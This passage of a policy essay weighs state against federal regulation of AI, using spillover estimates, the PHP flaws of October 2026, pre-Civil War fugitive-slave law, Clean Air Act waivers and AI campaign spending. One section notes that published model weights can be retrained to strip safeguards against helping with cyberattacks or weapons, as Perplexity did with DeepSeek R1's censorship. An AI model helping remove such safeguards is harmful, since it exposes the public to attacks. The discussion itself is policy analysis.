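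As with robotaxis, k depends on the rule. Colorado's requirement that a lender or employer explain a refusal helps the person who receives the explanation. An audit that exposes a fault in a widely used tool could help applicants everywhere, if the vendor fixes the fault for all its customers. New York City's bias audits could have had this effect, but so few employers published an audit that outsiders learned little.

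Election deepfakes are hard to classify as local or interstate. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The recipients were all in New Hampshire, but a political consultant from Louisiana had commissioned the recording and a company in Texas had placed the calls. A stricter rule in Louisiana or Texas might have prevented the harm, but all of the benefit would have gone to New Hampshire. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant, and a jury acquitted him in 2025. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

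How many people a deepfake affects also depends on the office being contested. A fake recording of a candidate for mayor matters mostly to one city, whereas a fake that changes the result of a Senate race affects the whole country. The effect may be small, since Biden won the New Hampshire primary easily and nobody has shown that the calls changed the result.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in the programming language PHP, which runs on an estimated 70% of websites, disrupted services in many countries within days in October 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI helped find them. The security firm Calif found the first in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Google's security team Wiz independently found the flaws some weeks later, using OpenAI's and Google's models. Either flaw could let a stranger without a password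 run programs on almost any server that used PHP.

Many operators took their sites offline in the two days before PHP's developers released the repairs on October 21, as the cyber agencies of the European Union and Britain had advised. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that the Dutch government shut down its main public websites and DigiD, the login that residents use for public services. Britain, Finland and France also suspended some services, as did banks and airlines in Japan.

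*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Amazon said that attackers had begun probing four days before the flaws became public.

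The attacks mostly failed. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on October 22 that they had not seen one succeed. By October 26, one group's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers had taken control of decoys that another researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. The security firm Trail of Bits had built an attack method that worked under normal conditions, but kept it private. No organization had publicly confirmed a break-in. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

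This case is good evidence of how far such a harm can travel. The attempts came from dozens of countries, and a server in Ohio was as exposed as one in Osaka. The precautions alone imposed burdens across several continents. If a single state had passed a rule preventing these flaws, nearly all the benefit would have gone to people outside it, so k would have been close to 1. But the case is weak evidence of how often AI will cause such harm, because researchers used AI to find the flaws for the defenders, and the counts of attempts do not show whether the attackers used AI too.

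It is also unclear whether a stricter rule would have helped. Calif said it had used only generally available models. If a state had banned the sale of these models to protect against hackers, the flaws might have stayed hidden for longer, and attackers might have found them first. A high k means a rule's effects spread widely, whether the rule is good or bad.

The decision to shut down a website was much more local. The Dutch government accepted more disruption than most others, and Dutch residents bore most of the inconvenience. National and even local governments can reasonably differ on how cautious to be with their own services, although they all depend on the same repair.

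### Biological misuse and released model weights

Frazier argues that AI has made biological weapons easier to create, and cites researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale who warned that synthetic pathogens may escape detection. How much AI raises the chance of an attack is still disputed. The likely reach of an attack is clearer, because past events that did not involve AI give some idea of it. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax from New Jersey. They killed five people in Florida, New York, Connecticut and the Washington area, but none in New Jersey. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a contagious disease would travel further. Covid-19 reached most of the world within a few months.

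Model weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training an AI system, and anyone who has them can run the system. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The model avoided topics that the Chinese government censors. In February, the American company Perplexity retrained it to discuss those topics and published the result. China's rules on what AI may say had shaped the original model, but China could not enforce them on copies abroad.

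Perplexity's change was harmless to Americans, but the same method can remove a model's safeguards against helping with a cyberattack or a weapon. Released weights are mainly a way of spreading other harms. The two-state illustration assumes that each state's strictness does some good by itself, but this assumption doesn't hold for released weights. If 49 states forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model and one allows it, the 49 laws may achieve almost nothing.

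### A rough ranking by reach

For a harm that falls evenly on everyone in the country, k depends on the state's population. California has about 12% of the US population, so its k would be about 0.88. Wyoming's would be above 0.99. A city has a higher k than its state for almost any harm, since people in the suburbs count as outsiders.

The ranges below are for a medium-sized state. They are rough judgments and not measurements.

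| Harm | Who bears it if a state is too lenient | Likely k | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center noise | Neighbors | Under 0.05 | High, except near a border |
| Robotaxi crashes | People on nearby roads | 0.05 to 0.2, more if the rule leads to a software fix | Fairly high |
| Data center water use | Users of the same river or aquifer, and people near power plants | 0.1 to 0.6 | Low |
| Biased hiring tools | Applicants, including some in other states | 0.2 to 0.5 | Low |
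| Election deepfakes | Voters, and everyone whom the winner governs | 0.2 to 0.95 | Low |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Users of the same software anywhere | Above 0.9 | High |
| Biological misuse | Potentially anyone, if the disease is contagious | Above 0.9 | High for reach, low for likelihood |
| Released model weights | Anyone whom a user of the model harms | Above 0.9 | Fairly high |

The two ends of the table are fairly secure, since data center noise is unlikely to travel further than a computer virus. The order of the last three rows means little, because their k values are all close to 1 and released weights could contribute to both of the others. The middle rows could easily move up or down if the facts changed. For example, more remote work would raise k for hiring tools, and a rule about deepfakes in school board elections would have a low k.

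The ranges for noise and ordinary robotaxi crashes fall below both thresholds from the illustration, 0.24 for similar states and 0.6 for very different ones. This favors local rules. The ranges for cyberattacks, contagious disease and released weights are above both, so even states that disagree sharply would do better under a reasonable national rule. For hiring tools, the answer depends more on how much the states differ than on k. If residents of Texas and New York want roughly the same protection from a biased tool, a national rule would fit both states almost as well as local rules. The thresholds would change if costs did not rise as s²/2, so they are no more exact than the guesses about k.

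### Spillovers beyond the country

Congress can disregard a rule's effects on foreigners, just as a state can disregard its effects on other states. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. Suppose half the benefit of a rule falls abroad and Congress counts only the benefit to Americans. In the illustration with two similar states, Congress would choose a uniform rule of 4 instead of 8, and the average loss would be 10 instead of 2. Local rules would do worse, because each state would ignore the benefit to foreigners and to most Americans.

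Congress can consider the interests of people abroad, as a state legislature can consider those of people in other states, but in neither case can those people vote the legislators out. Congress also has no authority over most of the places where the harm may start. If it had banned the release of dangerous model weights, the law would have bound a company in California but not DeepSeek. Moving the decision from Sacramento to Washington deals with spillovers among the fifty states, but for the harms at the bottom of the table, it leaves a large part of the problem to agreements between governments.

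## Whether a local choice can stay local

A rule can involve outsiders even when most of its direct effects are local. In 1850 Congress let the settlers of Utah and New Mexico decide whether to allow slavery, but in the same package of laws it required people in the free states to help catch anyone who escaped from slavery. If the settlers allowed slavery, a marshal in Boston might have to arrest someone who had escaped from their territory.

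### The Fugitive Slave Act

Under the Constitution, a person who escaped from "service or labour" in one state to another "shall be delivered up" to whoever claimed that labor. In 1793, Congress passed a law to enforce this clause, but slaveholders depended on state judges and jails to carry it out. In 1842, in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law protecting accused fugitives. Justice Joseph Story added that the federal government could not compel state officers to enforce federal law. The next year, Massachusetts forbade its officers to help slave catchers, and Pennsylvania and Rhode Island soon did the same, as the historian H. Robert Baker recounts in *Personal Liberty Laws*.

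Congress therefore designed the law of September 18, 1850, to work without the states. The terms of the U.S. Congress' *Fugitive Slave Act* favored the slaveholder at every step:

- Federal courts could appoint commissioners to issue arrest warrants and decide cases without a jury.
- A slaveholder could prove a claim with written statements taken in the home state, while the accused person could not testify.
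- A commissioner earned $10 for sending the person back and $5 for refusing.
- A marshal who would not carry out a warrant owed the slaveholder $1,000. If a prisoner escaped, the marshal owed the full value of that person's labor.
- Officers could order bystanders to help. Anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed an arrest faced up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, and another $1,000 in damages for each person lost.

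The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 covered escapes from any "State or Territory", so a territorial legislature that allowed slavery could burden free states with returning people who escaped, long before the territory became a state. Massachusetts voters, for example, had no say in the slave code that New Mexico's legislature passed. In practice, the burden came from the older slave states, because few people were enslaved in Utah and New Mexico.

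### How northern states resisted

In April 1851 more than 300 men marched Thomas Sims, who had escaped from Georgia, through Boston to a ship that took him back. Returning him cost the federal government $20,000, according to Baker's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*. Two months earlier, a crowd made up mostly of Black Bostonians had freed another prisoner, Shadrach Minkins. By 1853 slaveholders had recovered about seventy people under the act, far fewer than escaped each year.

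Vermont resisted the federal fugitive slave law almost immediately. VTDigger's *Then again federal fugitive slave law met stern opposition in Vermont* (2025) describes a state law of 1850 that required state's attorneys to bring any accused fugitive before a judge. If the judge did not release the prisoner, the state paid for a jury trial. No other state passed a new law of this kind until after 1853.

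The Kansas-Nebraska Act convinced many northerners that the South had broken its side of an old bargain, and they became less willing to keep theirs. In March 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke Joshua Glover, who had escaped slavery in Missouri, out of jail. Wisconsin's highest court freed his rescuers and then ignored an order from the US Supreme Court to send it the case. In 1855 Massachusetts required a slaveholder claiming a fugitive to produce at least two witnesses with no property interest in the accused person. Anyone who seized a person who was not a fugitive could go to prison for five years. The Supreme Court upheld the federal Fugitive Slave Act in 1859 and declared conflicting state laws void, but Baker finds that the ruling had little effect on the resistance.

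Southern politicians who defended local control of slavery had thus demanded a federal law that overrode local control in the North. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, it complained that fourteen states had "deliberately refused" to meet their constitutional obligations. Each section's laws affected the other, because a person who was a slave under one state's law might be free under another's. Once that person crossed the border, the two states could not both enforce their laws.

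AI law contains no similar duty. If California bans a chatbot, police in Texas do not have to shut it down. The nearest equivalent is the ordinary rule that Texas courts must generally enforce a judgment for damages that a Californian wins against a Texas company in a California court.

Story's limit on federal power also survives in the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on sports betting. Congress therefore can't order state officials to enforce a federal AI law, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, only let state attorneys general opt in.

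### Dred Scott and Douglas's answer at Freeport

An army surgeon took Dred Scott, an enslaved man, from Missouri to the free state of Illinois and then to a fort in present-day Minnesota, where the Missouri Compromise banned slavery. After returning to Missouri, Scott sued for his freedom. On March 6, 1857, the Supreme Court ruled against him by 7 to 2.

Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black Americans could not be citizens of the United States, so Scott had no right to sue in federal court. Taney also held that Congress could not ban slavery in a territory, since a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law. He added that a territorial legislature therefore could not ban it either, which was the objection Jefferson Davis had raised in 1850. Scott's case did not involve a ban by a territorial legislature, but under Taney's reasoning settlers could allow slavery but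 not prohibit it until statehood.

Lincoln ran for Stephen Douglas's Senate seat the next year. At Freeport, Illinois, on August 27, 1858, he asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could still lawfully exclude slavery. Douglas said they could, whatever the Court decided, because slavery could not exist "a day or an hour anywhere" without "local police regulations", the everyday laws that helped owners control the people they held. A legislature that opposed slavery could therefore keep it out with "unfriendly legislation". This answer became known as the Freeport doctrine.

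Lincoln replied at Jonesboro in September that slavery could take hold without friendly laws. Dred Scott's master, for example, had held him in Minnesota, where federal law prohibited slavery. At Alton in October, Lincoln argued that if a territory could use unfriendly laws to defeat a constitutional right, a northern state could use them to block the return of fugitive slaves. Douglas supported the Fugitive Slave Act, so he could not easily accept that conclusion.

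New Mexico gives some support to both Lincoln and Douglas. Officials there held a few people in slavery before the legislature passed any slave code, as Lincoln would have expected. But few slaveholders took the risk of moving there. Southern Democrats also later demanded a federal slave code for the territories, which they would hardly have needed if Taney's ruling had been enough to protect slaveholders.

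### Whether states could use general law after preemption

If Congress barred states from passing AI laws, a state could try something like Douglas's method with laws it already has. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, largely under state product liability and negligence law that was not written for AI. A large verdict in such a case could change a product's design as effectively as a statute.

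Some supporters of preemption expect these laws to remain. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that existing law makes new state rules unnecessary. But they also complain of "endless frivolous claims" by trial lawyers, so they might be less happy with general law if states began to use it heavily against AI companies.

Congress could close this route through its choice of words. A federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements that differ from federal ones. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that this blocked injury suits over devices that regulators had approved after detailed review, since a jury's verdict can also impose a requirement. The next year it allowed a suit over a prescription drug's warning label, because Congress had not written a similar clause for drugs. A federal AI law that displaced all state "requirements"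 might therefore end many lawsuits, while one that displaced only AI-specific laws would not.

The comparison with Freeport has another weakness. Douglas thought slavery needed help from local law, so a legislature could discourage it by doing nothing. But an AI model can run in a state with no AI laws, so the state has to act to discourage its use, by letting people sue or by prosecuting a company.

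Data centers are a closer match because they usually need local permits, power and water. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But residents of a county that keeps out a data center can still use, or be harmed by, a model that runs somewhere else.

### The California effect and the race to the laxest rule

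In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large, rich market to other places. His main example was car exhaust. Carmakers built cars that met California's limits so they could sell there, and Congress let other states adopt the same limits. A company is likely to follow one state's rule everywhere if it can't afford to leave that state and if separate versions would cost more than a single strict one.

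Frazier and Thierer think California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are using this power to "impose their will on the rest of the country". They note that the four states produced almost a quarter of more than 1,000 AI bills. But the four also have almost a quarter of the country's people, so the figure does not show that they legislate more than their share. Frazier and Thierer also cite a forecast that Colorado's 2024 law would reduce employment by over 30,000 jobs and output by $5.5 billion, but nobody can check it because the law never took effect.

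The 1850s provide no good parallel to the California effect. No manufacturer redesigned a national product to satisfy one state's law on slavery.

The 1850s offer a better parallel for the opposite fear, that the laxest rule will spread. In June 1858 Lincoln warned that the Supreme Court might next decide that no state could exclude slavery. A case already in the courts had begun in 1852, when a New York judge freed eight people whom a Virginia family was taking through New York City on the way to Texas. The state's highest court upheld the decision in 1860, but the Civil War began before the US Supreme Court could rule on whether slaveholders had a right to pass through a free state with their slaves.

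One state's lax rule can spread through a modern market, as happened with credit cards. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers in every state the interest rate that its home state allowed. South Dakota soon removed its limit, and Citibank moved its card business there. Other states kept their limits, but those limits no longer protected residents who borrowed from a bank in South Dakota.

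A company can also move its operations to escape a rule. In December 2016 California canceled the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no permit to test them. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, but listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor.

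A company gains less by moving when a state regulates sales or use. An AI company that left San Francisco for Austin would still have to follow California's chatbot rules when it served Californians. Competition among states to have the laxest rules therefore threatens rules on testing and building more than rules on sales. Released model weights are an exception.

### What the Constitution allows after Ross

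The 2023 case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* tested how far one state may influence business in others. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept with less than 24 square feet of space each. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states.

The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it in practice controls business elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the main concern is laws that discriminate by favoring a state's own businesses over outsiders. The producers had conceded that California's law did not discriminate.

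The pork producers also relied on an older test, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this too, by 5 to 4, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Three of them doubted that judges could weigh the welfare of pigs against the cost of pork, and four thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden (two took both positions). Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the test, so an AI company can still use it to challenge a state law, although it would need strong evidence of the burden.

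The law professor David Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, expects most state AI rules to fall within states' ordinary power to protect their residents. He points out that "nothing in the Constitution requires regulatory efficiency or private economic gain", and that federal law can displace state law but its absence cannot. Under this doctrine, a California rule on how a developer treats users in California is safer than one on how it treats users in Ohio. *Ross* settles only what states may do when Congress has not legislated, and Congress could override a rule that the Court would have allowed.

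### What AI companies have done

AI companies have sometimes applied one place's rule everywhere and sometimes withheld a product from the place that made the rule.

| Company | Local rule or order | Response | Where the response applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | California's freeway ban, November 2026 | Stopped freeway rides | Every market |
| Character.AI | California's first companion chatbot law, October 2025 | Barred under-18s from open-ended chats | Across its service |
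| Slingshot AI, maker of the therapy chatbot Ash | Illinois's ban on AI therapy, August 2025 | Blocked its app | Illinois |
| Sony | Illinois's law on face scans and other biometric data | Does not sell its robot dog, which recognizes faces | Illinois |
| Meta | European Union technology rules | Withheld a model that could interpret images, July 2024 | European Union |

Character.AI is an uncertain example of the California effect. The company announced its change about two weeks after the governor signed the law, but several families were already suing it, and the lawsuits may have mattered more than the law.

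Five cases are too few to show which response is more common, but they suggest that the cost of separate versions matters. A company can block an app by location, or change a notice, an age check or a single feature for one state, at little expense. It has less reason to run different safety practices for the same fleet of cars, and once it posts a safety framework online for California, people in every state can read it.

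A state's strict rule stays local if companies respond by withholding the product there. Illinois residents lose access to a product that might have helped some of them, while people in Indiana can still use it. This is close to what supporters of local choice want, as long as most of the benefits and harms fall on the person using the product.

### Money in state elections and legislatures

Missourians influenced Kansas by voting there illegally, and southern congressmen influenced New Mexico by promising support. AI companies and their investors lobby and spend money on campaigns, which is legal, and residents still cast the votes. Much of the campaign money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

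California has attracted the most attention. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence its politics in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Meta accounted for nearly $30 million, including $20 million for a committee to support candidates who favor fewer AI rules. It also spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying, far more than in any earlier year. OpenAI spent about $155,000 on lobbying and Anthropic about $200,000.

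The spending increased in 2026. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that by late October, technology interests had supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, puts spending by Silicon Valley companies and investors at $50 million or more. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Grow California, whose main donors are a cryptocurrency billionaire and a venture capitalist, spent another $24 million, so AI was not the only interest involved.

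At least nine Democrats with business support won seats. One of them, Mark Pulido, trailed the labor leader Ada Briceño in her campaign's polls before the primary. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, and Briceño did not reach the general election. She blames the money, which is plausible given the amount, though she is not a neutral judge of why she lost.

Meta and Google are based in California, so they are not outsiders there in the way that Missourians were in Kansas. They have also spent heavily elsewhere. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August 2026 more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from these two companies, had gone to state races, including some in Alabama, Ohio and South Dakota. Most of the AI groups' advertisements did not mention AI, so voters who saw them might not have known what the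 sponsors wanted.

Meta's plans were larger. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills across the country and was putting $65 million into two others. These figures may overlap with the state totals.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta also focused their lobbying in New York on particular bills, such as the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The governor signed the act after negotiating changes to it, but the spending does not show who persuaded her.

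Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the act, then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants one set of national rules to override state AI laws, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records. Jenkins's figures total about $27 million because they include other groups.

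Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money worked, since Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents did. His loss could still discourage other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that large political funds have a "chilling effect" even on legislators who are not targets. However, California and New York passed new chatbot laws later in 2026.

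Not all outside money favors weaker rules or national control. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, says it supports state and local legislation and opposes federal efforts to freeze it. By June it had raised $80 million. Anthropic has given it $40 million but, according to Sledge, barred it from spending that money on elections. Both networks supported the Republican Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

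AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races, but Stan reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. The new technology groups did better in California's legislative races, where almost all their favored candidates won. State races usually get less news coverage, so advertising may influence them more, but some of those candidates would probably have won anyway.

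A state can limit voting to its residents, but it has no comparable way to keep corporate money out of its elections. Montana banned corporate spending on its campaigns in 1912, after mining companies had dominated its politics. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012 because it had ruled two years earlier that corporations have a constitutional right to spend on elections independently of candidates.

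## Ways to divide authority over AI rules

Congress can choose something between leaving AI rules to the states and writing one rule for the whole country, as it usually has with earlier technologies. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines aviation, food labels, nuclear power, car exhaust and other fields. Congress rarely took over a whole field, and it usually replaced the state rules it removed with federal ones. It overrode state laws mainly when they conflicted and threatened to split up a national industry, when one state was about to impose its rules on everyone, or when the work needed federal expertise.

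The study is better evidence of what Congress can agree on than of what works. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the national regulators of drugs and nuclear power of slowing innovation too much. They also found that Congress often settled the division of authority in stages. Bullock gives the example that nobody could have sensibly decided who should regulate airport noise a few years after the first flight, because modern airports did not exist.

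### A national floor

A national minimum standard reduces the harm that a state with lenient AI rules causes in neighboring states. It does not limit the compliance costs that a state's rules impose on companies elsewhere, since states may still set stricter rules.

A minimum standard can also go out of date. The federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 for more than fifteen years after 2009, while prices rose and many states set higher rates. A minimum standard for AI could become useless much faster.

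It can also be hard to tell whether a state's rule is stricter than the floor or just different. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions cover more organizations than California's, but California's give people more ways to refuse or appeal a decision. If Congress adopted either state's rules as the national floor, a court might have to decide whether the other state's rules met it.

### Splitting development from use

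Congress could instead regulate how companies build AI models and leave the use of those models to the states, as Frazier proposed for frontier models. No state could then make a developer retrain a model for the whole country. Congress divided authority over electricity in a similar way in 1935. It gave a federal regulator authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states, as Bullock describes. The Supreme Court was still deciding cases about that division in 2016.

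The line would be harder to draw for AI, because many harms that appear in use come from how a company trained the model. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) points out that a business using someone else's model cannot see the training data or change the weights. ARI concludes that only rules for developers can fix a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. A state could still ban employers from using AI at all, but ARI considers that a blunt and unlikely remedy. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where development ends and deployment begins.

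The June 2026 draft of that act defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and deciding whether the model was safe enough to deploy. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to judge a state law by its effect, not its label. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. By the same reasoning, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's law on automated decisions, and possibly many states' chatbot rules for children.

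*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter reply to Bullock, argues that he overlooked the word "model". The draft defined a model as a set of learned numbers, and it preserved state laws on products built around one. A chatbot company can usually comply with a child safety law without retraining a model, for instance by adding filters, age settings and a way to direct suicidal users to help. Many of these companies do not train models.

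The newsletter is probably right about most existing chatbot laws, and ARI overstates its case on hiring. New York City's auditors calculate impact ratios from a tool's results, without seeing its weights. But an employer that learns of a bias may need the developer to fix it, and filters do not catch everything. If a state fined chatbot companies for every harmful answer, developers would face heavy pressure to train their models differently. Some companies also keep retraining a model after release, so they develop and deploy it at the same time.

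Bullock's earlier article suggests that Congress could avoid much of this dispute by listing the kinds of state law its own rules replace, such as transparency laws for frontier developers, and leaving the others alone.

### Preemption with an end date

Congress can also block state laws for a fixed period, after which the states regain their powers unless Congress acts again. This limits the compliance costs that one state's laws impose outside that state while legislators learn more about a technology. But states that cannot enforce their laws produce no evidence about whether those laws work, so legislators may have learned little by the end of the period.

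Bullock thinks even three years may be too long. When he wrote in November 2025, ChatGPT had been public for less than three years. He suggests two years might be short enough if Congress preempted only narrow categories of law.

A temporary limit on state authority may last past its original end date. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

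The June draft had a different flaw. Roll Call reported that it would have ended both CAISI's authority and the preemption after three years, so the states would have regained their powers just as federal oversight lapsed. Congress could protect the public better by ending the preemption early if the federal agency missed its deadline for writing rules.

### Federal standards that states enforce

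Congress can write a single rule and let states help enforce it. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how it did this with nutrition labels. State leaders had feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, so Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Food companies could print one label for the whole country.

For AI, this arrangement would correct spillovers of both benefits and harms if the federal rule was good. It would also provide some protection if federal officials lost interest. In his 2026 article, Bullock worried that the June draft relied on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns.

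Rubenstein calls such partnerships "cooperative federalism" and warns that they will not produce agreement on what the rules should be. They also fail when a state protects only its own residents. In the 1970s, some states met federal limits on local air pollution partly by letting power plants build taller smokestacks. The air nearby became cleaner, but the wind carried the pollution to other states. Congress restricted the practice in 1977.

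A state attorney general might neglect a case against a local AI company whose victims live elsewhere. Congress could reduce that risk by letting any state sue when its own residents are harmed. Congress would still need a federal enforcer, because it can't order state officials to sue.

### Agreements among states

States can coordinate without a federal rule by passing the same law or signing a compact, a formal agreement that binds its members. Some compacts need the consent of Congress. In section 102 of the Clean Air Act, reprinted in OpenJurist's *Air Quality and Emission Limitations*, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to encourage both. An agreement can correct spillovers among its members and spare companies from following several different rules, but the state that causes the most harm has little reason to join.

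Members can also leave. Northeastern states created the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. New Jersey's governor announced in 2011 that the state would withdraw, and it returned in 2020 under another governor. Members can still buy electricity from plants in states that never joined.

State legislators have already tried to coordinate on AI. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Colorado's 2024 law came out of a working group of legislators from many states, but no other state had passed a similar law as of September 2025.

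A state can avoid acting alone by passing a law that takes effect only if enough other states pass similar ones. Connecticut and Maine did this in 2013 and 2014 with laws requiring labels on genetically modified food. Vermont's law had no such condition, and less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode state labeling laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the food industry was worried less about Vermont's law than about similar laws being considered in roughly half the states. States that begin to coordinate successfully may therefore prompt Congress to override them.

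### National rules with a waiver for California

The Clean Air Act's rules for cars are the best-tested example of a national rule with a local exception. California issued the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case that other states need not follow. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965, and in 1967 it barred states from setting their own.

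It made an exception for states that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966. As an EPA notice explains, California was the only one. The arrangement now works as follows:

1. California adopts a standard and asks the EPA to waive the federal ban on state rules.
2. The EPA must agree unless it makes one of three findings. These are that California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with the act's requirements on matters such as the time carmakers need to comply.
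3. Other states may then adopt California's standard, but it must be identical.

Carmakers therefore face no more than two sets of standards, the federal one and California's, as the EPA (2024) says Congress intended. This limits the compliance costs that one state's rules impose elsewhere without forcing every state to accept the federal level. To compare rules that differ in several respects, Congress decided in 1977 that California's standards could qualify if, taken together, they were at least as protective as the federal ones. The state could then allow more carbon monoxide in return for tighter limits on nitrogen oxides.

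The exception became important nationally. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) reports that the EPA had granted more than 100 waivers. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, which covered over 40% of newly registered cars and other light vehicles.

But California's power has depended on who governs in Washington. The EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in March 2008, and President Obama told it to reconsider in January 2009, according to an EPA history of the request. The agency granted the waiver that June. It withdrew part of a 2013 waiver in 2019, under President Trump, and restored that part in 2022, under President Biden.

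California's argument from local conditions was also weaker for greenhouse gases than for smog. Mountains trap smog over Los Angeles, so the state had an unusual need for strict limits, but carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a car emits it. California could reply that hotter weather makes its smog and wildfires worse, and that it had to show a special need for its standards as a whole rather than for each one.

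In May 2025 Congress canceled three waivers, including one that would have let California end sales of new gas-powered cars from 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. California sued, and the case is still pending.

On June 12, 2026, the EPA announced that it was sending Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009 (Holland & Knight, 2026). California argued that Congress could not use the shortcut because a waiver is not a regulation. Judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA's action on September 2, saying that the agency had asked her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

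The administration appealed. On November 4, senior Senate Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, arguing that Howell had violated a statute by interfering with the Senate's internal rules. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). If Congress does cancel them, a later president could not easily restore California's powers.

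Congress could copy this arrangement for AI by letting one state, such as California, set a stricter standard for frontier models and letting other states adopt it word for word. This would work well for reports and audits but less well for rules on training, because a developer that trained only one model would in effect apply California's rule to everyone. The state would also keep this power only as long as it had support in Washington, as was true of the territorial legislatures in Utah and New Mexico.

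### How the European Union divides the work

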